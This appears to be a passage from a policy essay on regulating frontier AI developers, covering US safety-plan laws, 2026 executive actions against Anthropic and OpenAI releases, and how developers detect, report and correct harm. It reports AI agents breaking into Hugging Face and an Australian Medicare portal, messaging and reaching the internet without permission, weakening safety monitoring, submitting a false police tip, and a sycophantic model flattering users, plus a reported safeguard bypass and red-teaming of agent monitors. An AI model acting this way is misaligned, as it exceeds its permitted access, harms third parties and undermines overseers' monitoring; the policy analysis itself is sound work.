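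Developers could also respond strategically. ARI expects that when one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next cycle. A company that wants to avoid the cost then has a reason not to demonstrate the safeguard. Another might gladly demonstrate it, because its rivals would have to pay for it too. The more common reaction would depend on which companies could adopt the safeguard most cheaply, much as Kotowski and colleagues found with large firms that know their own costs.

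#### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would leave more of the judgement to private firms. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, describes it as a national version of the three state laws, with audits and two additions. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards, and every large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess whether its plan reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

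These firms would judge the plan itself, so the draft goes further than Illinois. Trahan's office argues that private firms can adapt faster than a federal regulator. But the firms would depend on developers for their income, and one known for strict assessments might lose clients to a more relaxed one. To prevent this, ARI's blueprint would send the fees through a fund that the regulator controls, limit how much a firm can earn from one developer, and eventually have the government choose one of each developer's two examiners. ARI also doubts that a healthy market of such firms exists yet.

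The draft would raise the Center's authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let state attorneys general share enforcement with the federal government. In return, it would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and injured people could still bring ordinary lawsuits. ARI opposes blocking any state law on frontier AI unless the federal replacement meets its minimum conditions, one of which is that government sets mandatory standards. Under the draft, the Secretary could set standards, but if the Secretary chose not to, the private firms would decide what was acceptable. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the bill by early December 2026, according to Newsweek.

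#### A duty of care

Legislators could also keep the requirements for written plans as they are and add a general duty to take reasonable care. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to undergo annual audits. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the introductory findings, which are not binding. US Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a draft bill that would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users.

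Under such a duty, a company with an undemanding plan could no longer defend itself by showing that it had followed the plan, because a court or regulator could decide that a careful developer would have promised more. Blackburn's version could also cover the medicine case, which the three state laws do not. Like other open-ended duties, it would leave companies guessing what is required and courts judging them in hindsight, but a published plan might reduce both problems by recording why the company thought its precautions were sufficient.

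#### Regulating the company as a whole

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment on "entity-based regulation", Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that governments should focus on the companies that develop the most powerful AI, not on individual models. A company might come under supervision, for example, if it spent more than a certain amount on AI research. The regulator could then look at how the company handled security, internal use and risk in general. They think this approach would last longer than a threshold based on training, because developers can improve a model in ways that the threshold doesn't capture. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, also advised on Carnegie's 2026 report.

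The American laws already regulate companies, rather than individual models, to some extent. They exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the main duties, count affiliated companies together, and require plans to cover internal use as well as release. ARI would instead set the threshold at $100 million a year in training spending. Neither threshold determines how demanding a plan must be. A company could write an easy plan for its whole organisation as readily as for one model, so regulating companies helps with easy plans only if the regulator can judge what it finds. This approach could also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a focus on the largest models could give the public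 "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same focus.

### Whether companies promise less once the law applies

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its safety plan, each promise it adds creates legal risk. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to" and to keep ambitious goals out of the plan.

Anthropic's arrangement is consistent with this worry. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic can now revise its voluntary goals without changing the plan it offers the state as its legal commitment. The separation may also have honest reasons, since a policy meant to try out new ideas needs to change more often than a legal document.

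It is much less clear that the law caused Anthropic to weaken its promises. The company began weakening them in October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and Karnofsky's reasons for the 2026 rewrite had little to do with fines. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Competition explains that pattern at least as well as fear of a $1 million penalty.

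Keeping the voluntary policy in a separate document may not exempt it entirely from SB 53. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. California's Attorney General could also argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a "frontier AI framework", because the statute defines one as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic could answer that it has designated a different document as its framework, and no court has yet ruled on this.

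SB 53 probably affects careless companies differently from careful ones. According to its findings, not all developers were reporting consistently. A company that had published nothing now has to produce a plan and keep to it, but one that had promised a great deal has a reason to move its boldest commitments out of its plan. Minimum standards set by the government would limit how much a company could remove, but it would still risk a penalty for breaking any promise above the minimum, and none for leaving that promise out.

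## Government decisions without published rules

In June 2026 the US federal government began to influence when developers could release their most powerful models, and to whom. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and officials decided on each model individually without publishing any criteria. By contrast, a company that departs from its Californian safety plan is breaking commitments that it wrote itself and that the public can read.

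### What officials can do with a free hand

An official with wide discretion can act on the day a danger comes to light, even if nobody listed that danger beforehand. An American agency making a regulation normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them, which usually takes months. Officials can also act on information they can't publish, such as intelligence that a hostile state is trying to use a particular model. Shavell's analysis favours stricter control in that situation, where the state knows of a danger that companies underestimate.

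The same freedom makes it hard for companies to prepare, because a developer may first learn of a requirement from the letter enforcing it. If officials restrict one company's model and leave a rival's alone, outsiders can't tell whether the rival's model was safer or its executives had better political connections. An official who can block a product worth billions can also hint, without putting it in writing, that the company should drop a lawsuit or change how its chatbot answers political questions. Courts may not help much, because judges need a standard to measure the decision against and tend to trust the government on national security.

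The European Commission also relies heavily on judgement when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. But it works from a published Act and Code, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

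The government's access can begin up to 30 days before those partners get the model, and the partners may get it well before the public does. If the partners had it for two weeks before a general release, officials could have had it for about six weeks.

The order binds federal agencies but not developers, who face no penalty for declining to take part. It also gives companies no right that they could enforce if officials treated them badly. It includes a disclaimer that it is not intended to authorise compulsory licensing. An article on the law and policy site Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed licensing this way without a statute to support it. But the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

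Supporters saw the order as a way to organise what companies were already doing. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* cites OpenAI's programme that gives trusted cyber defenders early access, and argues that a standard process would let the government learn sooner what new models can do. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had the right structure but should have been mandatory.

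### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. Fable was a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

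The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a regulation would need. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic said the tester had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public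 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

If Sacks was right, officials used their discretion well. They learned of a serious flaw and had the model offline within hours of sending a letter. If Anthropic was right, officials shut down two products over something that competitors' products could also do. Outsiders could not tell which account was right because the government had not published its evidence or the letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later.

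The legal basis was weak in places. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses it meant. It was also unclear whether answering a foreign user's question exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights and Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the controls did not already cover it.

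Commerce could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggests. It could also argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this danger. But neither argument easily justifies cutting off every foreigner from every use.

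*The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the charitable explanation that officials may have been trying to deal with a safety problem using the only legal tool they had ready, export control. That would explain why an order about weak safeguards was written as an order about foreigners. It would also be an argument for giving officials a better tool. Those harmed by the order included people defending computer systems, who lost access to the models without warning, according to the policy institute CEPA.

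Some evidence suggests unequal treatment. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic since February, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the Commerce Department acted to punish Anthropic. A published threshold would have let people check whether other models had crossed it.

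The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls by the end of the month, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. A ban can therefore have most of its effect, good or bad, before a court considers it.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone but changed its plans at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said this sort of government process should not "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

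OpenAI had no legal duty to wait those 12 days, but Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner had explained why in August, in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing authority decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it early and when the public may buy it, and the administration was now doing all three. No single step amounted to licensing, but the forced withdrawal in June gave every developer a reason to treat the next request as an order.

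The strength of that reason depends on what a company expects if it refuses. Suppose it fears a 19-day ban like Anthropic's, and a day of withdrawal would hurt it as much as a day of delay. It should accept a 12-day delay only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 63% (12 ÷ 19). But withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is probably worse than launching late. If each day of withdrawal is three times as bad as a day of delay, the company should wait whenever the chance is above 21%. OpenAI also had to decide before anybody knew that Anthropic's ban would last only 19 days.

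Critics with quite different politics agreed with Conner. The Center for American Progress is on the left, while the Foundation for American Innovation generally favours lighter regulation. In the latter's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted that the June order would lead to compulsory licensing declared the prediction correct on the day GPT-5.6 appeared. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, observed that the request to OpenAI also weakened the theory that only Anthropic would face restrictions. The government still treated the two companies differently, asking OpenAI to delay a launch but ordering Anthropic to cut off existing users.

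"Licensing" is in one respect too generous a term. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements, get a decision and appeal against a refusal, but OpenAI had none of these protections.

### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner's article for Lawfare lists basic facts that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. In November 2026, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

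The NSA has a good reason to keep its tests secret. If it published them, hackers could learn which abilities worry it most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Publishing the procedure wouldn't create these risks, even if it showed which official makes the decision, how long it may take and where a company can complain. In August, a group of senators made roughly this distinction in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office. They asked the administration for an unclassified account of its process and standards, with a classified annex if necessary.

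The senators also warned that customers may choose a Chinese model if they think a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off an American one, according to the passage quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) added that Congress needed to see the framework to write good legislation.

Conner's main fear is favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could let the Republican Party use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and leave the Democrats waiting. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor go ahead because the president's family had invested in it. These examples are hypothetical, but if something like this did happen, the public might never learn of it.

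Independent testers would provide some protection. But according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November (*AP sources*, 2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office.

### A company pledge and an official warning

On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump on "super intelligence", the administration's term for very advanced AI. They accepted responsibility for developing their technology safely and endorsed "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was legally voluntary and specified no consequences for companies that ignored it. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said the next day that the country could not depend on voluntary commitments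 that might turn out to be "empty declarations".

The commitments have since become more precise. At a meeting on 3 December, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to hire outside auditors and set up safety teams by 31 December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). They are also to publish a process by that date for stopping models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Independent board committees must meet by 31 January 2027. The public will be able to check whether a company hired an auditor on time, but not how good the auditor is. There is still no stated penalty for missing a deadline.

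In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its test models had taken unintended actions in the real world, the Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate repairs or companies that avoided responsibility (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

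This demand was open-ended and had no new legal duty behind it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members discussed no new laws or rules at the Force's first official meeting on 15 October. They still had to build the system for companies to send their reports. The Force's 120 days to settle the government's approach end in February 2027. The administration prefers to rely on liability for harm, which may explain why it has issued warnings instead of regulations.

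| Government action | What it asked of companies | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Give the government early access to covered models | None on companies; taking part is voluntary |
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Stop foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding until lifted, but on disputed authority |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Release GPT-5.6 to a small group first | None |
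| Accord, 29 September | Adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| Task force notice, 9 October | Report incidents promptly and repair harm | No new duty |

A company may still obey a notice that it could legally ignore, because the people who sent it have other powers. But the notice gives little guidance on how to comply. The developer in the medicine case could not tell whether three months counted as "delayed", or even whether bad medical advice was the kind of incident the Force meant. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says the notice is about "rogue behavior", which suggests something more like an agent acting outside its instructions.

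### Whether courts can check these decisions

The courts have examined Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic more thoroughly than they did the export controls. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked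 the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Californian ruling is the best evidence that the administration has used security powers for an unrelated purpose, although it concerned the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department. It also shows that a court can protect a company when officials leave evidence of their motives. But the appeals court accepted a broad claim about security, and even specialists found the outcome hard to predict. Rozenshtein, for example, had called the designation "legally dubious" in June. Both rulings came at least six months after the dispute began, which would be far too late to help a company facing a 19-day ban.

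### Putting the power in a statute

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order a company to shut down or restrict a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of human control. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch". The maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

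The larger fine would equal 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company might in theory pay that to keep its best model running, though few would want to defy a federal emergency order in public.

The bill would have suited the June case better than export control did, because officials could have restricted the model for everyone without falsely presenting foreigners as the problem. It is less clear that the bill would have applied, since a user who tricks a model into finding software flaws has not caused a loss of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. It could include or exclude such cases, but either way companies would be able to read the rules before an emergency.

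Some power of this kind has wider support than the anger over June might suggest. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also thought the government should be able to block a model with unacceptable risks, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

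### Criteria, reasons and appeal

Published criteria would let a developer check its model before release and let everyone else compare how officials treated different companies. Legislators would need time to write the criteria, but they would do so before an emergency, so officials would lose little speed during one. The greater drawback is that fixed criteria can fail to cover a new danger. A clause allowing action against other severe and imminent harms would help, but it would also bring back some of the officials' discretion.

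Writing down reasons would take officials hours, or perhaps a day if they had to separate secret evidence from the rest. If Commerce had needed to give written reasons in June, it would have had to explain which military uses it feared and why other models were different.

An appeal delays a ban only if the company can keep its model running until the case is over. Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm a day, and a ban costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day. The ban is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. An official who has a credible report on a Friday evening may well think the chance is higher than that, and should not have to wait for a hearing before imposing a ban. If experts examine the flaw over the weekend and put the chance at 1%, each further day of the ban costs $40 million more, on average, than the harm it prevents.

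This favours acting first and reviewing soon afterwards, as in ARI's proposal for 72-hour emergency orders. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to go to court by the evening of Monday 15 June or let Anthropic's models return. The company would still bear the loss from a mistaken order over those three days, and judges would have to assess technical and possibly secret evidence very quickly.

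None of this would have helped OpenAI, which received a request and had no order to appeal. Officials who find formal orders slow or embarrassing could make more requests. A statute could discourage this by requiring them to record every request to delay or limit a release, and to publish it once the model is out.

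## Finding, reporting and correcting harm after release

In October, federal officials told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. Somebody also has to notice the harm before anyone can report it, and somebody has to check afterwards that the repair worked. A developer may do well at one of these steps and badly at the next, so it makes sense to judge its conduct at each step separately.

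### Seven steps

| Step | In the medicine case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff notice that scattered complaints describe the same bad advice | Nobody can start on any of the other steps |
| Report | The developer tells users and any authority concerned | Doctors don't know to check on patients, and other developers don't look for the same fault |
| Stop | The developer blocks the advice or takes the assistant offline | More patients come to harm during the investigation |
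| Repair | The developer contacts patients who stopped their medicine and pays for the damage | The victims bear the loss |
| Find the cause | Engineers discover, say, that training rewarded agreeing with users | The developer blocks the advice about one drug and misses the rest |
| Prevent recurrence | The developer changes the training, adds a test and puts someone in charge of complaints | The next model has the same fault |
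| Verify | People outside the team check that the fix works | The developer closes the case too early |

A developer can often stop a harm before it understands the cause, and it should usually report the harm before it has done either. Suppose four patients a day stop taking a medicine they need because of an AI assistant's advice. By the time complaints begin, after two months, 240 patients have stopped. If the developer takes three more months to act, another 360 follow. An effective block within a week of the first complaints would have spared about 330 of those 360, even if finding the cause still took three months.

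### Four incidents and their dates

The dates below come mainly from the two companies and the Australian government.

| Incident | Where the model was running | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told others | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | ChatGPT, open to the public | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April, in a post by Sam Altman | Rollback on 28–29 April |
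| Medicare portal breach (OpenAI) | Internal training and evaluation | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September, by email to the agency | Agency was securing the portal by 14 September |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Internal test of hacking ability | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, though a first alert came on 27 June | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Test stopped on 19–20 July, main model on 25 July |
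| False police tip (Anthropic) | Internal automated test | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | The public on 9 October | Live internet access off for internal evaluations by 9 October |

The 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the BBC, one user who had stopped taking medication said ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, so the medicine case is plausible. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Within two days, complaints made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version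 the next day. A reviewer could fairly criticise the release and praise the response, the reverse of the likely verdict in the medicine case.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected the 2026 intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, reported the break-in to law enforcement and changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. At the time of the disclosure, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said publicly five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved, and had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood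 Research, to investigate.

The Medicare breach did less damage, but OpenAI handled the reporting worse. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the government's first public account, reports that an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the effects "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated figures, not individuals' medical data, but he called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)).

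OpenAI had sent its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that the agency was also slow to respond. Its staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).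 The government now plans an AI safety regulator and a legal duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026)).

Anthropic's false tip came from a test in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used the police form on it to report an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. This is a common kind of under-inclusive rule, since whoever wrote the list didn't think of a murder inquiry. The police system flagged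 the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

### Harm before release, and harm outside it

Of the four incidents, only the GPT-4o update harmed people through a product the developer had released to them. The other three arose in testing or internal use, so a duty that begins at release would not have covered them.

Harm from a released model can be hard to separate from harm from a developer's internal use. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when Anthropic used it in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, was a version of the model that the US government had cleared for broad release days earlier. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A law could put Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police in either category, depending on whether the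 law's duties apply to the model or to the activity.

Internal use can also be more dangerous than public use. Developers often switch off safeguards during tests to find out what a model can do. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is a strong reason for covering internal use, at least where the model can reach other people's computers.

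Outside organisations run some tests. On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the limits of an evaluation it had begun on 25 July. The next day it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The Institute controlled the test conditions and saw the problem first. A reporting duty that names only developers would leave the Institute to decide whether to give prompt notice.

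### Noticing takes the longest

OpenAI took about 55 days to record the Medicare breach and another 29 to send its email. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in its logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and another 11 to publish. Faster reporting would therefore have saved at most a month in the first case and a week and a half in the second. Most of the delay arose because the companies weren't looking for the incidents, or were looking in the wrong place.

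ChatGPT's users noticed the sycophantic update because they were using it. No one was interacting with the model during the internal tests, so the main evidence was the test records, and there were far too many for people to read. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search billions of earlier runs.

Searches can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic examined about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth in August, dating from January, while gathering records to share with METR. This is a good argument for giving outsiders access, because preparing for it revealed a case that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million records, and a first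 scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no other case as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added the police form and other incidents that the company considered much less severe.

OpenAI publishes reports on cases of misbehaviour it finds in its own agents. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. ABC News reported two more on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Other developers can learn from these reports which faults to look for. The reports are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that searches harder will find more cases.

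A warning is also useless if the person who sees it doesn't pass it on. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, closed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

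The decision of 27 June was a judgement, and hindsight makes it look worse than it probably did at the time. Still, a fixed rule to stop any test that leaves its limits would have been cheap. If stopping a test costs $50,000 in lost work, and one such alarm in a hundred comes before a breach that costs $10 million, each stop avoids an average of $100,000 in breach losses. OpenAI is now writing rules roughly like this, which will set the severity levels that trigger escalation, the teams that must respond and who may pause or end a run.

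### Tools for correcting a model

A warning is usually the fastest correction. It doesn't change the model and works only if people read it, but in the medicine case it is the only tool that would reach patients who had already stopped their tablets. A filter on requests and answers may take a few days to build, and it has to catch bad advice in all its forms without blocking a nurse who asks how to take a patient off a drug safely.

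Retraining changes the model's tendencies, so it can work in conversations that a filter's designers did not anticipate. It is slower than filtering, and the developer needs to test the retrained model again because it may have new faults. Meanwhile, the developer can restrict access, for instance by blocking medical questions or accepting them only from hospitals that check the answers.

In a rollback, the developer puts the previous version back into service. OpenAI's 2025 rollback took about 24 hours. A rollback works only if an older version is safer and still available, and it can break products that other companies have built on the new one. If no version is safe, the developer can withdraw the model entirely, but then everyone who was using it well also loses it. A hospital that relies on the model to translate for patients may be worse off without it.

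Developers can combine these tools, starting with a quick, crude fix and then replacing it with a better one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and afterwards promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

### Pauses and the halt system

A pause interrupts the developer's own work, so it suits harm that comes from training or testing. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on 18 August 2026. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes that pause and what followed. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. The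 company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The same document describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this would help only once somebody gives the order. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the hacking test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 27 June the system would have made no difference, because the staff had decided against stopping. The rules about who must respond to an alarm probably matter more than how quickly the system can stop a model.

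No law required OpenAI to pause or specified what it had to prove before resuming. The pause lasted 11 days, and outsiders had to rely largely on the company to know whether it had fixed the problem by then. Some independent checking has taken place. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's agents. They found several gaps and learned that the company had not been monitoring reinforcement learning at all when they began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The last of the seven steps should look like this outside testing, although the researchers needed OpenAI's agreement to do it.

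### Copies nobody can call back

Most of these tools work only if the developer controls the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy and run it without contacting the developer. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the files, and some put them back online.

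The developer of such a model can still issue a warning, publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the old one. Careful deployers will switch, but people who prefer the faulty version can keep it, and those who never hear of the warning will keep it too. An official recall has the same limit, because an order can stop a company from supplying a model but can't delete files from other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, could restrict access to the research model in the Hugging Face case because it held the copies.

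Open weights also help with correction. Outsiders can look for faults without asking permission, and deployers can repair a model that its developer has abandoned. Hugging Face's staff used open models to reconstruct the attack on their systems. But a developer that publishes weights cannot fix serious faults later, so it has to do more of its search for faults before release. It could also ask organisations that build on the model to register an address for safety warnings, as carmakers keep lists of owners.

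### How often approved products turn out to be unsafe

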